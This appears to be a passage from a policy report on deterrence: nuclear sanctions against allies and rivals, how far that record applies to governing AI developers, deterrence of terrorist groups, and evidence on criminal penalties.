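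The timing partly supports Miller's argument. American protection was much older than the sanctions laws, and South Korea started a programme while American troops were still stationed there. However, it did so just after some of them had left, as the protection account would predict. Iran's case is consistent with both explanations. The 1979 revolution ended its close relationship with Washington, removing both the ties that made American sanctions damaging and the protection that made a bomb less useful. Iran began its weapons programme in the following decade, while Iraq was attacking it. Taiwan's case supports Miller more strongly. The United States broke off diplomatic relations with Taiwan in 1979 and then ended their defence treaty, which should have made a bomb more attractive, yet American pressure still stopped the programme in 1988.

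Norms may also have kept states from seeking nuclear weapons. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970, members without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept inspections. Most scholarly accounts of proliferation treat the treaty as irrelevant or marginal, according to a memo from the Stanton Foundation (2016). But when Miller included treaty membership and dependence in the same model, both significantly reduced the odds that a state would pursue the bomb.

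He doubts that the treaty would have been enough on its own, because Libya, Pakistan, South Africa and South Korea all began programmes between 1970 and 1976, though four programmes in six years are not much evidence. Fuhrmann points out that the treaty may have discouraged even states that had not joined it, and that it began too close to the sanctions laws for their effects to be separated. But a general norm should have restrained Iran and Iraq as well as America's friends, so it explains less well than sanctions why states with few American ties kept starting programmes.

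Another possible explanation is that states wanted the bomb but found it too hard to build. The major exporters of nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in the 1970s to control sales, and Macdonald notes that this coincided with the new sanctions laws. Miller doubts that export controls do much unless someone punishes those who break them. He also asks why they would have stopped only states aligned with the United States, when the Soviet Union belonged to the group too. This is a good reply, but export controls probably matter more than he allows. He reports that European allies sold enrichment or reprocessing technology to seven countries before 1980, including Pakistan, Iraq and Taiwan, and he knows of no clear state-sponsored transfer from Europe since. If American pressure ended those sales, it deterred facilitators and so denied other states the means to build a bomb.

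There is good evidence that threatened sanctions deterred some states. The threats probably had the most effect on governments that relied on the United States and would otherwise have considered a bomb. Miller's figures can't show how many such governments there were, or exactly how much threatened sanctions, American protection, the treaty and export controls each contributed to deterring them.

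### Would Washington punish a friend?

The threat affects America's friends most, but Washington is also most reluctant to hurt them. Jayita Sarkar, a historian who reviewed the book, lists several exceptions. President Jimmy Carter let nuclear fuel go to India after Congress tightened the law in 1978. Washington needed Pakistan's help after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, so it tolerated Pakistan's weapons programme and sent the country military aid. Sarkar concludes that the sanctions laws mostly reassured worried members of Congress and "in reality did little".

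Miller concedes the exceptions but thinks policy still changed a great deal. Before 1964 the United States rarely threatened sanctions and had considered helping France get the bomb. Later it pressed even close allies to stop seeking one. The two exceptions, India and Pakistan, are not good tests of Sarkar's conclusion because both had started their programs before 1976. A waiver for a state already far along could still encourage other states, since their governments may conclude that they can escape punishment if Washington needs them for something else.

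*Would the U.S. Sanction Allies Seeking the Bomb?* (Highsmith, 2023) examines the laws that would apply to an ally today. Newell Highsmith worked on nuclear sanctions as a lawyer at the State Department for 28 years. The harshest of these laws is the Glenn Amendment, which applies when a state without nuclear weapons tests one or receives one from abroad. It ends most aid, arms sales and government credit, forbids American banks to lend to that state's government, and bars exports of many controlled technologies. The president cannot waive it. Merely leaving the NPT and its inspections would trigger a ban on arms sales by the US government, which the president also cannot waive.

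Laws like these make the threat more credible because the president doesn't have to decide each time whether punishing a friend is worthwhile. But Congress can still change them. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and over the next six months Congress passed a series of laws that let the president lift the sanctions. Both countries nonetheless kept losing foreign investment well after the official penalties ended. An ally considering nuclear weapons today could reasonably hope for relief but could not know when it would come or how much of the damage would remain.

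The laws have gaps as well. A state can enrich uranium to weapons grade without breaking its safeguards agreement, as long as inspectors can watch, so it can come close to a bomb without a clear violation. Many allies receive no American aid and so have none to lose. The long-term credibility of American nonproliferation commitments also depends on domestic consensus, according to Bell (2023), and Saunders worries that party polarisation is eroding support for arms control agreements.

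### Broken promises

A government also has to believe that restraint will spare it from punishment, and the American record on this is poor. Miller describes this problem in *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a commentary for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, but severe sanctions remained, and the United States invaded in 2003. Libya's ruler, Muammar Qaddafi, gave up his programmes in 2003 in exchange for sanctions relief and informal assurances about his security. Eight years later, the United States backed the NATO air campaign that overthrew him.

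Iraq had obstructed inspectors for years, which gave other governments a reason to distrust it, and NATO intervened in Libya over a civil war, not over weapons. But a ruler deciding whether to give up a weapons programme may care less about why they were attacked than about whether a nuclear weapon would have prevented it.

Iran is the clearest case of a broken bargain. *Getting the Balance Right* (Millar, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) reports that under its 2015 agreement with six powers, Iran cut its stockpile of enriched uranium by 98 per cent and shut down two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, despite evidence that Iran was complying. Iran then resumed enrichment that the agreement prohibited. In the formula from the first section, *r*, Iran's chance of being punished if it complied, had risen close to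 *p*, its chance of being punished if it did not, so American sanctions gave it little reason to comply.

In June 2025 the United States bombed Iranian enrichment sites, and that September the UN sanctions that had been lifted under the agreement came back into force. By September 2026 the United States and Iran had gone to war. Because Iran now expects bombing and war as well as sanctions, its future choices will be weak evidence of the effect of economic penalties alone.

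North Korea broke promises too. In 1994 it agreed to freeze plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The freeze held for eight years, but American fuel deliveries ran late, reactor construction fell far behind schedule, and North Korea secretly began enriching uranium. It expelled inspectors in December 2002 and tested its first weapon in October 2006. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions within days and tightened them sharply in 2016 and 2017, but by mid-2019 North Korea had nearly three dozen nuclear weapons.

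The United States had little trade to withdraw from North Korea, which does more than 80 per cent of its foreign trade with China. The later sanctions failed, and North Korea has kept its weapons. Millar and colleagues blame lax Chinese enforcement, a network of front companies and large-scale theft by hackers. Enforcement has become harder since March 2024, when Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored violations.

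Broken promises probably weaken threats against hostile states the most. South Korea has had decades to see the benefits of good relations with Washington, and the treatment of Iran need not change its view much. A hostile government has no such experience. It also has few American ties to lose, so changing its behavior usually takes sanctions by many countries together and a believable offer to lift them, which broken promises have made harder to make.

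### How far the nuclear record applies to AI

States could give up the bomb without giving up nuclear power. In Miller's 2017 study, 28 countries built or ran power reactors between 1945 and 2009 without pursuing nuclear weapons. Their reactors also gave other governments leverage over them. Only 12 countries made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, while 31 had nuclear energy programmes, so a state that broke the rules risked its electricity supply. Some AI developers depend on imported chips in a similar way. But a model that can find software flaws for a company's own engineers can also find them for an attacker, so giving up the dangerous capability may mean giving up a profitable product. The threatened penalty would then have to be larger, to outweigh the lost profit as well.

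Governments run nuclear weapons programmes, and the main American sanctions laws punish the state. But private companies build most of the leading AI models. Sanctions on a country would partly hurt people who have no say in what its companies train, and sanctions on a company may fail if its government compensates it or orders it to continue.

Detection was difficult even for nuclear programmes. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq, partly because its analysts expected Iraq to begin with a power reactor. Iraq was secretly acquiring enrichment technology instead, and by the 1991 war it was probably only a few years from a crude weapon. Large AI data centres are hard to hide, but their outward appearance reveals little about what a model inside is learning to do. AI also has no equivalent of a nuclear test, which seismometers can detect and which triggers sanctions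 under the Glenn Amendment with little dispute over whether they apply.

The nuclear and AI cases differ most in who depends on whom. Miller's evidence of deterrence comes from states that relied on the United States for trade, arms or protection, and some countries that want advanced AI also rely on it. China, the main rival of the United States in AI, does not depend on it for protection, so Washington can threaten to restrict China's access to technology and markets but not to withdraw protection. Many of the leading developers are in the United States, and no foreign government has the leverage over Washington that Washington had over South Korea in 1975.

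## Does it matter whether an actor answers to a constituency?

An actor's constituency is the people who can withdraw support it needs, such as voters, a ruling coalition, investors, staff or sympathisers. South Korea's leaders gave up their reprocessing plant partly because they needed American protection and trade to stay in power. An armed group with a constituency can lose recruits, money, hiding places, territory and any prospect of governing, and a threat to those things may deter it even if its members are ready to die.

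Other groups seem to have nothing like that to lose. A committed actor values its cause far above life, liberty, property or standing. An absolutist actor is a committed actor that will not give up any part of its goal, whatever it stands to gain or lose. The usual argument is that threats can deter a committed actor with a constituency, but not an absolutist actor without one. Most of the evidence comes from terrorist groups, a few of which wanted weapons that could kill thousands.

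### Supporters as a restraint

National movements usually have to live among the people they claim to fight for. A Hoover Institution analysis of Israel's experience argues that this makes them far more sensitive to the local population than movements with a worldwide religious aim. The Irish Republican Army (IRA) and the Palestinian movement Fatah had no other population to turn to. Osama bin Laden may have expected devastating retaliation against Afghanistan, where al-Qaida had its bases, but he and his Arab followers saw the country as a small corner of the Muslim world.

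On the same analysis, a group becomes easier to deter as it comes to resemble a state. Its leaders acquire territory and institutions, get used to the benefits, and limit their attacks to avoid losing those benefits. But winning votes isn't always enough to make a group easier to deter. Hamas had voters to please after the Palestinian elections of 2006, yet leaders in Damascus financed and directed its armed wing, and Israeli pressure affected them less.

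The National Academies' *Discouraging Terrorism* (2002) lists six audiences that terrorist groups care about: potential recruits, their own members, host societies, the media, the enemy's public and world opinion. Only some of these are constituencies, since a group needs recruits and somewhere to live but can do without the enemy's approval. An attack that pleases one audience may repel another, and sympathisers may withdraw their support if the violence looks incompetent or needlessly cruel. The report admits that very little was known about how these relationships work.

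Writers on mass-casualty weapons have used the same idea to explain why most terrorists never tried to kill on the largest scale. Brian Jenkins, an American terrorism researcher, argued in the 1970s that terrorists wanted a large audience rather than a high death toll. A massacre would horrify their sympathisers and unite their enemies. Jonathan Tucker's *Toxic Terror* (2000) examined a dozen cases of groups and individuals linked to chemical or biological weapons. Recurring traits among those who went furthest included the lack of an outside constituency, apocalyptic beliefs and a charismatic leader. This fits the argument, but a study of people linked to such weapons can't show how many groups without constituencies never took an interest in them.

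### When punishment wins supporters

A constituency can also make an actor harder to deter. Supporters may admire defiance, and a leader who gives in may lose them to a more extreme rival. Yasser Arafat had this problem as head of Fatah, because Hamas kept endorsing violence whatever he agreed to.

Punishment may also bring in new supporters. According to the National Academies, terrorists may welcome retaliation because it lets them pose as victims and helps them win over people who had taken no side, particularly if it kills civilians. *Deterrence and Coercion of Non-State Actors* (Payne, Bar and colleagues, 2008) describes how IRA leader Michael Collins ordered attacks in 1919–21 to provoke British reprisals that would unite the Irish public and trouble the consciences of politicians in London.

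The formula from the first section can include this effect. If punishment brings the actor new support worth *G*, the attempt is worth

*qB* − *p*(*S* − *G*).

In the first example, an actor facing a 40 per cent chance of losing 100 refrained because the attempt was worth −10. If the punishment also wins the actor support worth 30, the attempt is worth 30 − 0.4 × 70 = +2, so the actor goes ahead. If the support gained, *G*, exceeds the loss from punishment, *S*, making punishment more certain makes the attempt more attractive.

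Whether a constituency restrains an actor depends largely on whom its members blame. Israel imposed curfews, closures and military raids on Gaza and the West Bank after 2000, expecting ordinary Palestinians to press their leaders to stop the violence. Payne and colleagues report that this pressure never came. People who suffer whether or not they supported the attacks have little reason to turn against the attackers, and may be unable to restrain them.

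### Motivation and compatible goals

Trager and Zagorcheva sort terrorist groups by how strongly they are motivated, meaning how much more they value their political goals than things like life, liberty and property. They also sort the groups by whether the state trying to deter them, or someone it can influence, could accept some of those goals.

| | Some goals can be accommodated | Goals directly opposed |
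|---|---|---|
| **Weaker motivation** | Threaten life, liberty and property | Threaten life, liberty and property |
| **Stronger motivation** | Tolerate or grant some political goals, and threaten to reverse this if the group attacks | No lasting deterrence; use force and defences, and expect at most a temporary lull |

Strongly motivated groups whose goals are directly opposed to the state's come closest to being absolutist. Trager and Zagorcheva thought that, from the American point of view, only parts of al-Qaida fit this description. They recommend denial against all four kinds of group, because well-defended targets make terrorism less rewarding. Against an absolutist group, though, denial may obstruct attacks without deterring them. Al-Qaida and its affiliates kept plotting to attack aircraft in 2006, 2009 and 2010, when aviation was already among the best-protected targets in the world.

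The scheme's most original advice is for dealing with strongly motivated groups that have some acceptable goals. Such a group fears failing to achieve its goals, even if it may not fear prison. Many groups that might help an international network care most about a local conflict in which a distant power has little stake. That power can offer to stay out of the conflict if the group doesn't help the network, and threaten to join the other side if it does.

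Suppose a group values self-rule for its region at 1,000 and thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of getting it. Sheltering foreign terrorists would bring it training and money worth 50. A foreign government threatens to aid the group's local enemy if it catches the group sheltering them. That aid would cut the chance of self-rule to 40 per cent, a loss of 100. If the chance of detection is 60 per cent, the expected penalty is 60, which is more than the group would gain, so it refuses to shelter them. A group that cared twice as much about self-rule would face an expected penalty of 120.

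Trager and Zagorcheva conclude that strong motivation gives this kind of threat more force, because devoted groups are unwilling to run even small risks to their cause. That is true only if the forbidden act serves a purpose other than the cause. If the group wants the training to win self-rule, doubling its devotion doubles the value of the training as well as the harm it expects from the sanction, so the threat deters it no more than before.

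The state must also be able to take back the concession. Releasing captured militants strengthens a group without giving the state more leverage over it, because a strongly motivated group doesn't much fear their recapture. Staying out of a local war is a better concession because the state can enter the war later.

The same method can restrain several groups at once. A state too weak to pursue two groups at the same time can promise to concentrate on whichever proves more dangerous. Each group then has a reason to be slightly less violent than the other, and neither can trust the other not to do the same. But the policy tolerates some violence, which would be unacceptable if a single attack could kill thousands.

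### The test in the Philippines

Trager and Zagorcheva tested this advice against the case of the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF), which fought for Muslim self-rule in the southern Philippines. The MILF had opened its camps to foreign militants and worked with al-Qaida and Jemaah Islamiah, the network behind the Bali bombing of 2002. Government troops overran its main base in 2000, but it fought on, so military punishment alone had not been enough.

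After September 2001, the United States threatened to put the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF) on its list of terrorist organisations, while the Philippine government negotiated with the group over self-rule. In November 2002, the MILF promised to help the authorities arrest about 100 suspected members of the two networks. By 2004, it was giving the army intelligence on Abu Sayyaf, another armed group in the region, and on a kidnapping gang that had broken away from the MILF.

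This is good evidence because the MILF had previously done what the threats forbade and still could. But American officials were still warning it to cut its ties to Jemaah Islamiah in October 2003, which suggests that it complied slowly or only in part. Peace talks had also begun before the threats, so the promise of self-rule may partly explain its compliance. The MILF signed a final peace agreement in 2014 and its leaders later headed a regional government, which gave them much more to lose.

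In the comparison case, about 1,300 American and more than 3,000 Philippine troops attacked Abu Sayyaf in 2002. They killed several hundred members, but most of the group's leaders survived, moved to another island and resumed bombing. Trager and Zagorcheva take this as a sign of the limits of force. But the two groups were not very alike. Abu Sayyaf seems to have fought mainly for ransom, so on Trager and Zagorcheva's own classification it should have been a good candidate for ordinary threats of punishment.

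### Financiers, suppliers and early penalties

Even a group of fanatics needs help from people who don't share its fanaticism. For a large attack, these may include financiers, suppliers, forgers and landlords, many of whom have homes, businesses and bank accounts that a court can reach. Trager and Zagorcheva particularly emphasize financiers. A state can't find all of them in advance, but after a large attack it can concentrate its investigators on that case, and a reputation for doing so may deter future financiers. The state should therefore spend more on the pursuit than it would for punishment alone.

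States that sponsor terrorists are also easier to find than the terrorists themselves and usually have more to lose. A powerful victim is likely to match its response to the size of the attack, so a sponsor that risks supporting small attacks may refuse to support a very large one. But this depends on who controls whom, according to the Hoover Institution's analysis. Under the Taliban, Afghanistan identified so closely with al-Qaida that it risked war on the group's behalf.

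Large attacks also take long enough to prepare that governments can impose penalties early, and these can be milder because success is still uncertain. By 1996, Mohammed Atta had begun recruiting in Hamburg for the September 2001 attacks. Over the next five years the plotters arranged money, visas, housing and flying lessons. But most of these steps look innocent, so a government that punished everyone who took them would hurt many people who were planning no attack and weaken the assurance that law-abiding people will be left alone.

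### The sceptics

Trager and Zagorcheva were answering well-known scholars who doubted that terrorists could be deterred. Richard Betts thought deterrence could do little against terrorists because they leave no known location to retaliate against. Robert Pape, the critic of economic sanctions, wrote that many terrorists are willing to die and so don't fear punishment. Paul Davis and Brian Jenkins, in a 2002 study for the research organisation RAND, called the concept of deterrence too limiting and too naive for the war on terrorism.

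These positions are closer than they look. Davis and Jenkins preferred to speak of influencing terrorists, and they described a terrorist organisation as a system of leaders, financiers, foot soldiers and supporters. Trager and Zagorcheva used that description to argue for threatening the less committed parts. Their claim that a threat can stop a Philippine rebel group from sheltering al-Qaida is compatible with Pape's claim about a man who has already put on the explosives.

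By 2010, almost all scholars who had studied the question agreed that deterrence still had some use against terrorism, though few expected it to be reliable. They agreed partly because many of them defined deterrence broadly. Some included rewards for restraint, emergency services that limit the damage from an attack, and religious arguments against killing civilians. A cleric's ruling may well prevent a bombing, but it is not a threatened sanction, so the agreement is weaker evidence that threats of punishment work than it seems.

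Trager and Zagorcheva fairly argue that September 2001 does not prove al-Qaida could not be deterred, because the United States had hardly tried. By their count, it retaliated militarily after only 3 of about 2,400 anti-American attacks between 1983 and 1998. Bin Laden may have read its withdrawals from Lebanon and Somalia as weakness. Abu al-Walid al-Masri, a senior al-Qaida theorist, later condemned him for misjudging American power and bringing about the destruction of the only true Islamic emirate, so some people in the organisation evidently thought it had something to lose.

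### Ten conflicts

Payne and colleagues studied ten conflicts between states and armed groups, from the Barbary pirates of the 1780s to the Chechen war of 1994–2006. They counted deterrence as successful, at least for a time, if a group could still attack but refrained. They found several such cases and rejected the view that terrorists can't be deterred.

Threats of punishment seldom worked alone. Denial contributed significantly to most of the successes, and in most cases the state also offered something, such as limited self-rule or an amnesty. In 1805 the ruler of Tripoli agreed to stop seizing American ships after years of naval attacks, a march on his territory by a force meant to overthrow him, and a cash payment. He resumed the seizures once the War of 1812 drew the US Navy away. Years in hiding away from family and friends wore down the members of the Red Brigades in Italy and the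 Red Army Faction in West Germany.

Payne and colleagues conclude that deterrence is more likely when a group has central leadership, gets no decisive help from outsiders, operates where the state can reach it, and has goals that leave it some room to back down. They do not list having a constituency, and in their cases a leader's ability to control his fighters seems to have mattered at least as much. Britain could bargain with Collins because he could enforce a deal, while Arafat could not control even his own warlords.

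The study has some weaknesses as a test. All ten groups were already fighting or preparing to, so it provides little evidence about people whom threats deterred from taking up arms. Deterrence was rarely the state's aim, and it is hard to tell whether a group was frightened or exhausted. Ten varied cases are also too few to separate the effect of a group's goals from that of its leadership, sponsors or location.

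### Hizballah

Hizballah, the Lebanese Shia movement backed by Iran, has fighters, a political party and many supporters. In 1993 and 1996 Israel tried to stop the fighters' attacks by putting pressure on those supporters. It bombed roads, bridges and power stations and drove hundreds of thousands of Lebanese north, so that they and the government in Beirut would demand that Hizballah stop. Payne and colleagues judge that neither operation had the intended effect. The Lebanese government was too weak to restrain Hizballah, the movement depended more on Iran than on the Lebanese public, and civilian deaths turned opinion abroad and in Israel against the bombing.

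The 1996 operation nonetheless ended in a limited bargain. Trager and Zagorcheva report that Hizballah agreed not to attack targets inside Israel, and that Israel and its Lebanese allies agreed not to attack Lebanese civilians. Hizballah kept fighting Israeli soldiers in southern Lebanon. Israel could not deter Hizballah from pursuing its main goal, but did get it to limit where and whom it attacked.

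The restraint was mutual. After Israel killed Hizballah's secretary-general and abducted another leader, Hizballah bombed the Israeli embassy and a Jewish community centre in Buenos Aires. According to Payne and colleagues, Israel then refrained from killing senior Hizballah leaders between 1994 and 2006.

When Israel withdrew from southern Lebanon in 2000, it threatened heavy retaliation for any further attacks. Hizballah mostly kept within limits that both sides understood, but it tested them, and Israel neither responded strongly nor repeated its threats. In July 2006 Hizballah seized two Israeli soldiers, expecting Israel to tolerate it, but Israel went to war. Hassan Nasrallah, Hizballah's leader, said afterwards that he would not have ordered the operation had he known it would lead to such a war. He may have said this to excuse himself, since many Lebanese blamed him for the destruction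 and senior Shia clerics had criticised the movement. If so, he had a constituency that could restrain him.

The war seems to have made the threat credible again. In February 2008 a bomb killed Imad Mughniyeh, one of Hizballah's most important commanders. The movement blamed Israel and vowed revenge but did not fire across the border. The Hoover Institution's analysis attributes this to fear that Israel would attack more effectively than it had in 2006. The border remained largely quiet until October 2023, when Hizballah began firing at Israel in support of Hamas. Seventeen years is a long time for deterrence to hold against a movement with Hizballah's ideology, but because the movement depended on Iran, it is hard to say how much of the restraint was its own choice.

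### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious sect whose leader, Shoko Asahara, expected an apocalyptic war. In 1990 he and two dozen followers stood for parliament and all lost. The sect went on to develop biological and chemical weapons. It tried to spread anthrax in 1993, then released the nerve gas sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The sarin attacks killed about 20 people and injured thousands.

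Aum is the standard example of a group that can't be deterred, but Japan never really threatened it, so we can't conclude from its attacks that a credible threat would have failed. Legal protections for religious bodies discouraged the police from investigating, and the government gathered no intelligence on the sect. Aum met three of the four conditions that Payne and colleagues think favour deterrence: it had one leader, had no foreign sponsor and operated on Japanese soil. It didn't meet the fourth, because its goals left no room for compromise. It also had no supporters outside the sect who might have objected to its attacks.

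The sect does seem to have responded to risk. On 1 January 1995 a newspaper reported traces of sarin near its main compound. The sect then destroyed most of its sarin and dismantled equipment, according to a 2011 study by Richard Danzig and colleagues that drew on interviews with former members. When its leaders learned in March that the police were about to raid them, they ordered the subway attack to try to disrupt the raid. By then they expected punishment whether they attacked or not, so *r* had risen to *p* and the threat gave them no reason to hold back.

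Individual members also differed from their leader. Shortly before the sarin attack, one follower was supposed to load briefcases with botulinum toxin, a lethal poison, for release in the subway, but decided not to. In the ten conflicts they studied, Payne and colleagues found no other member who was held back by his own qualms.

### Backlash in Northern Ireland

In a 2009 study, Gary LaFree, Laura Dugan and Raven Korte tested whether six British measures against republican violence in Northern Ireland between 1969 and 1992 deterred attacks or provoked more of them. The measures included imprisonment without trial and the killing of IRA members in ambushes. For each, they estimated whether the risk of a new attack rose or fell afterwards, allowing for the time since the last one. Deterrence should lengthen the gaps between attacks, and backlash should shorten them.

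Only one measure, Operation Motorman, had results consistent with deterrence. In July 1972 the British army sent thousands of troops into districts of Belfast and Londonderry that the IRA had closed to them, and the risk of new attacks then fell significantly. Overall, the results supported backlash more than deterrence.

Governments tend to act when they expect trouble, so some of the increases might have come anyway. Motorman, the exception, is also hard to interpret. It took away the IRA's safe areas, which would have made attacks harder even for fighters who weren't afraid. It also came ten days after IRA bombs killed nine people in Belfast and disgusted many Catholics. The army may have succeeded partly because it moved when the IRA's constituency was least inclined to defend the group.

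### Sacred values

Psychologists have tried to observe absolutism directly by studying sacred values, which people refuse to trade for money or other material benefits, however large. Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues reported experiments in 2007 with 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Each person read about an imaginary peace deal that gave up something many of them held sacred, such as land for the settlers or the right of return for the refugees. Some read a version that offered only peace in return. Others read one that added either a large material benefit or a matching sacrifice by the enemy of something it held sacred.

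Among the settlers, 46 per cent said that giving up the land was never permissible, whatever the benefit. Adding the material benefit increased anger or support for violence among respondents who held such absolute views, but not among people who did not treat the issue as sacred. A painful symbolic concession from the other side reduced opposition among those with absolute views, although it brought them no material gain.

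Morteza Dehghani and colleagues extended the work to Iran's nuclear programme in 2009 and 2010. Somewhat more than a tenth of the Iranians they surveyed treated nuclear energy as sacred. These respondents were angrier about a deal to end the programme, and disapproved of it more, when it came with either economic rewards or threatened economic penalties. The result for penalties matters more here because it suggests that threatening sanctions can increase opposition among the people it is meant to persuade. The effect did not appear for nuclear weapons. The programme was only a few decades old, so a value doesn't need a long history to become sacred.

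These experiments measured how people felt about imaginary deals, and refusing a deal in a survey has no consequences. Leaders may also choose differently from their most devoted followers. Iran's government did agree in 2015 to limit its nuclear programme, but the deal let it keep enriching uranium, which may have made the limits easier to accept for people who saw nuclear energy as a national right. An authority facing such people might do better to avoid publicising the threatened penalty and to find a concession that recognises what they hold sacred.

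### A fixed type or a position on a scale?

Trager and Zagorcheva treat both of their characteristics as matters of degree, and the cases support this. Hizballah would not give up fighting Israeli troops in Lebanon but did stop attacking Israel itself, so it was absolutist about one demand but not another. The MILF's quarrel with Manila left the United States plenty of room for a bargain. Groups also change. Trager and Zagorcheva suggest that Egypt's success in crushing Islamic Jihad may have pushed some of the group's militants towards al-Qaida and a worldwide campaign by making their local goals unreachable.

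"Absolutist" therefore best describes a particular actor facing a particular demand at a particular time. A few actors are close to absolutist on every demand that matters. A small group that wants the present world destroyed, for example, has no partial version of its goal that anyone could offer or take away. Losing the 1990 election may have moved Aum toward absolutism by closing off the one route that required it to persuade outsiders.

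Before an attack, an observer can check whether an actor has accepted a ceasefire or dropped a method because its supporters disliked it. Either would show that the actor is willing to make trade-offs. The observer can also check whether the actor's money and recruits come from people who could leave, or whether it has cut its members off from everyone else. Surveys like those of Ginges and Dehghani could measure how common absolute views are in a large movement, but they are of little use for a secret group of 20 people.

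A pause in attacks is the least reliable sign that a group has been deterred. Trager and Zagorcheva warn that an undeterred group may stop attacking while it prepares something larger, and the state may mistake the pause for success. How a group handles its weapons and skills is better evidence than how often it attacks. In January 1995 Aum Shinrikyo destroyed most of its sarin but kept its chemists and some of the ingredients, and within three months it had made enough sarin to attack the Tokyo subway.

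## Do criminal penalties deter individuals?

A government that wants to deter an individual usually threatens prison. Economists and criminologists have studied that threat for decades, and they have better data than researchers who study sanctions or terrorism have, because ordinary crimes are frequent and police record them. Most of this research concerns burglars, car thieves and similar offenders. How well it applies to people who steal or misuse AI models depends on how closely such people resemble those offenders.

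### Becker's model

The modern theory of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker. In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), Becker assumed that a person commits an offence if he expects to gain more from it than from spending his time and resources on something else. On this view, criminals want much the same things as other people but stand to gain and lose different things by offending. The number of offences then depends on the chance of conviction, the size of the punishment, and anything else that affects the choice, such as what the person could earn lawfully.

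Becker's condition is close to the formula in the first section, but it also allows for attitudes to risk. Suppose country A catches half of its burglars and jails them for two years, while country B catches a tenth and jails them for ten. In both countries, a burglar faces an average of one year in prison per burglary. If he is indifferent to risk, both threats deter him equally. Country B's small chance of a long sentence deters him more if he dislikes risk, and country A's likelier but shorter sentence deters him more if he likes it.

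Country B's policy looks cheaper, since it needs fewer police and pays for the same number of prison years per burglary. Becker showed that if offenders disliked risk or were indifferent to it, a government could cut its costs by letting the chance of conviction fall towards zero and making punishments very severe. He thought this might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries convicted few criminals and punished them harshly. But judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is too severe. Early studies of American felonies had found that the chance of conviction usually affected crime more than the severity of punishment did, and Becker took this to mean that offenders like risk.

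### Certainty and severity

Those early studies compared US states, and the criminologist Daniel Nagin considers such comparisons seriously flawed. Crime rates may affect punishment as well as being affected by it, and prison reduces crime by locking offenders up as well as by any deterrent effect. In *Deterrence*, a review of the later research, Nagin picks out five studies of imprisonment that he finds convincing.

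One study was a randomised trial with people who had not paid court fines. The threat of imminent jail, even a short stay, made them much more likely to pay. The other four concerned heavier penalties. In California, where a third serious felony could bring 25 years or more in prison, people with two such convictions had arrest rates about 20 per cent lower than similar people with one. Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. In Florida, offending barely changed at 18, when young people move to the harsher adult courts. In a national survey, young men's estimates of their chance of jail for car theft rose by 5.2 percentage points when they reached adult age, but there was no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes.

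Nagin concludes that lengthening a sentence that is already long deters few people, if any. The evidence that policing deters crime is much stronger. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robberies rose sharply, while fraud, which depends less on visible policing, changed less. In Minneapolis, researchers doubled police patrols at randomly chosen high-crime spots, and calls about crime fell by 6 to 13 per cent. In *Criminal Deterrence*, a review of the economic research, Chalfin and McCrary (2017) likewise found considerable evidence that police and good lawful jobs reduce crime, and far less evidence that more severe punishment does.

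A larger estimate comes from Denmark, which greatly expanded its DNA database of offenders. Anker, Doleac and Landersø (2021) found in *The Effects of DNA Databases on the Deterrence and Detection of Offenders* that registration cut reoffending in the following year by up to 42 per cent. They estimated that raising the chance of detection by 1 per cent, say from 20 to 20.2 per cent, reduces crime by more than 2 per cent. These estimates apply to people the police already know and are weak evidence about first offenders, whose DNA is in no database.

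The certainty of punishment may matter more than its severity even if offenders don't like risk. Someone who is arrested can lose his job and the respect of his family, whatever sentence follows. Many offenders also know little about the penalties for particular crimes, according to the US Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs, so longer sentences may not change what they expect. The speed of punishment is harder to assess. The research company NSI (2024) ranks it second most important, after certainty, but Nagin points out that researchers have rarely measured it and that some offenders may prefer to get a prison sentence over with.

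Nagin concludes that the evidence on certainty is mostly about the chance of arrest, and doesn't show that sending more arrested people to prison deters crime. He also thinks police deter mainly as "sentinels", whose presence discourages people from committing crimes nearby. He found little evidence that faster responses or better detective work deter crime, though the Danish results suggest that identifying offenders afterwards can. Someone who walks away on seeing a police officer may fear arrest or may expect the crime to fail, so the effect of a patrol combines deterrence by punishment with deterrence by denial.

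### Hijackers

Airline hijacking is a useful case because it rose and fell quickly while governments tried several remedies. Hijackers seized or tried to seize 39 flights from US airports in 1969, but made only two attempts in 1973. Many hijackers wanted to go to Cuba, which did not treat hijacking as a crime until October 1970. Others wanted ransom, especially after a man using the name D. B. Cooper parachuted from an airliner with $200,000 in November 1971 and disappeared.

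Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, collected data on 1,101 hijacking attempts worldwide from 1931 to 2003. They had fuller data on 828, all before 1986, and used 826 in their statistical tests. They used the gaps between attempts to estimate whether the risk of another fell after governments acted, the same approach as in the later study of Northern Ireland.

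Governments introduced six main measures in less than two and a half years, too close together for the study to separate all their effects. Its main tests use three dates. Cuba made hijacking a crime in October 1970, and in January 1972 the United States ordered tighter screening of passengers and bags. The last date, February 1973, covers three measures: metal detectors in US airports, police officers at passenger checkpoints, and an agreement between the United States and Cuba to return or prosecute hijackers.

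The table converts the estimates of Dugan and colleagues into percentage changes in the risk of a new attempt. "No clear change" means chance could easily explain the result.

| Type of hijacking | After Cuba's 1970 law | After the 1973 measures |
|---|---|---|
| All | No clear change | −61% |
| From US airports | −39% | −80% |
| From other countries | No clear change | −48% |
| Diverted to Cuba | −34% | −62% |
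| Terrorist | No clear change | No clear change (−47%) |
| Not terrorist | No clear change | −63% |

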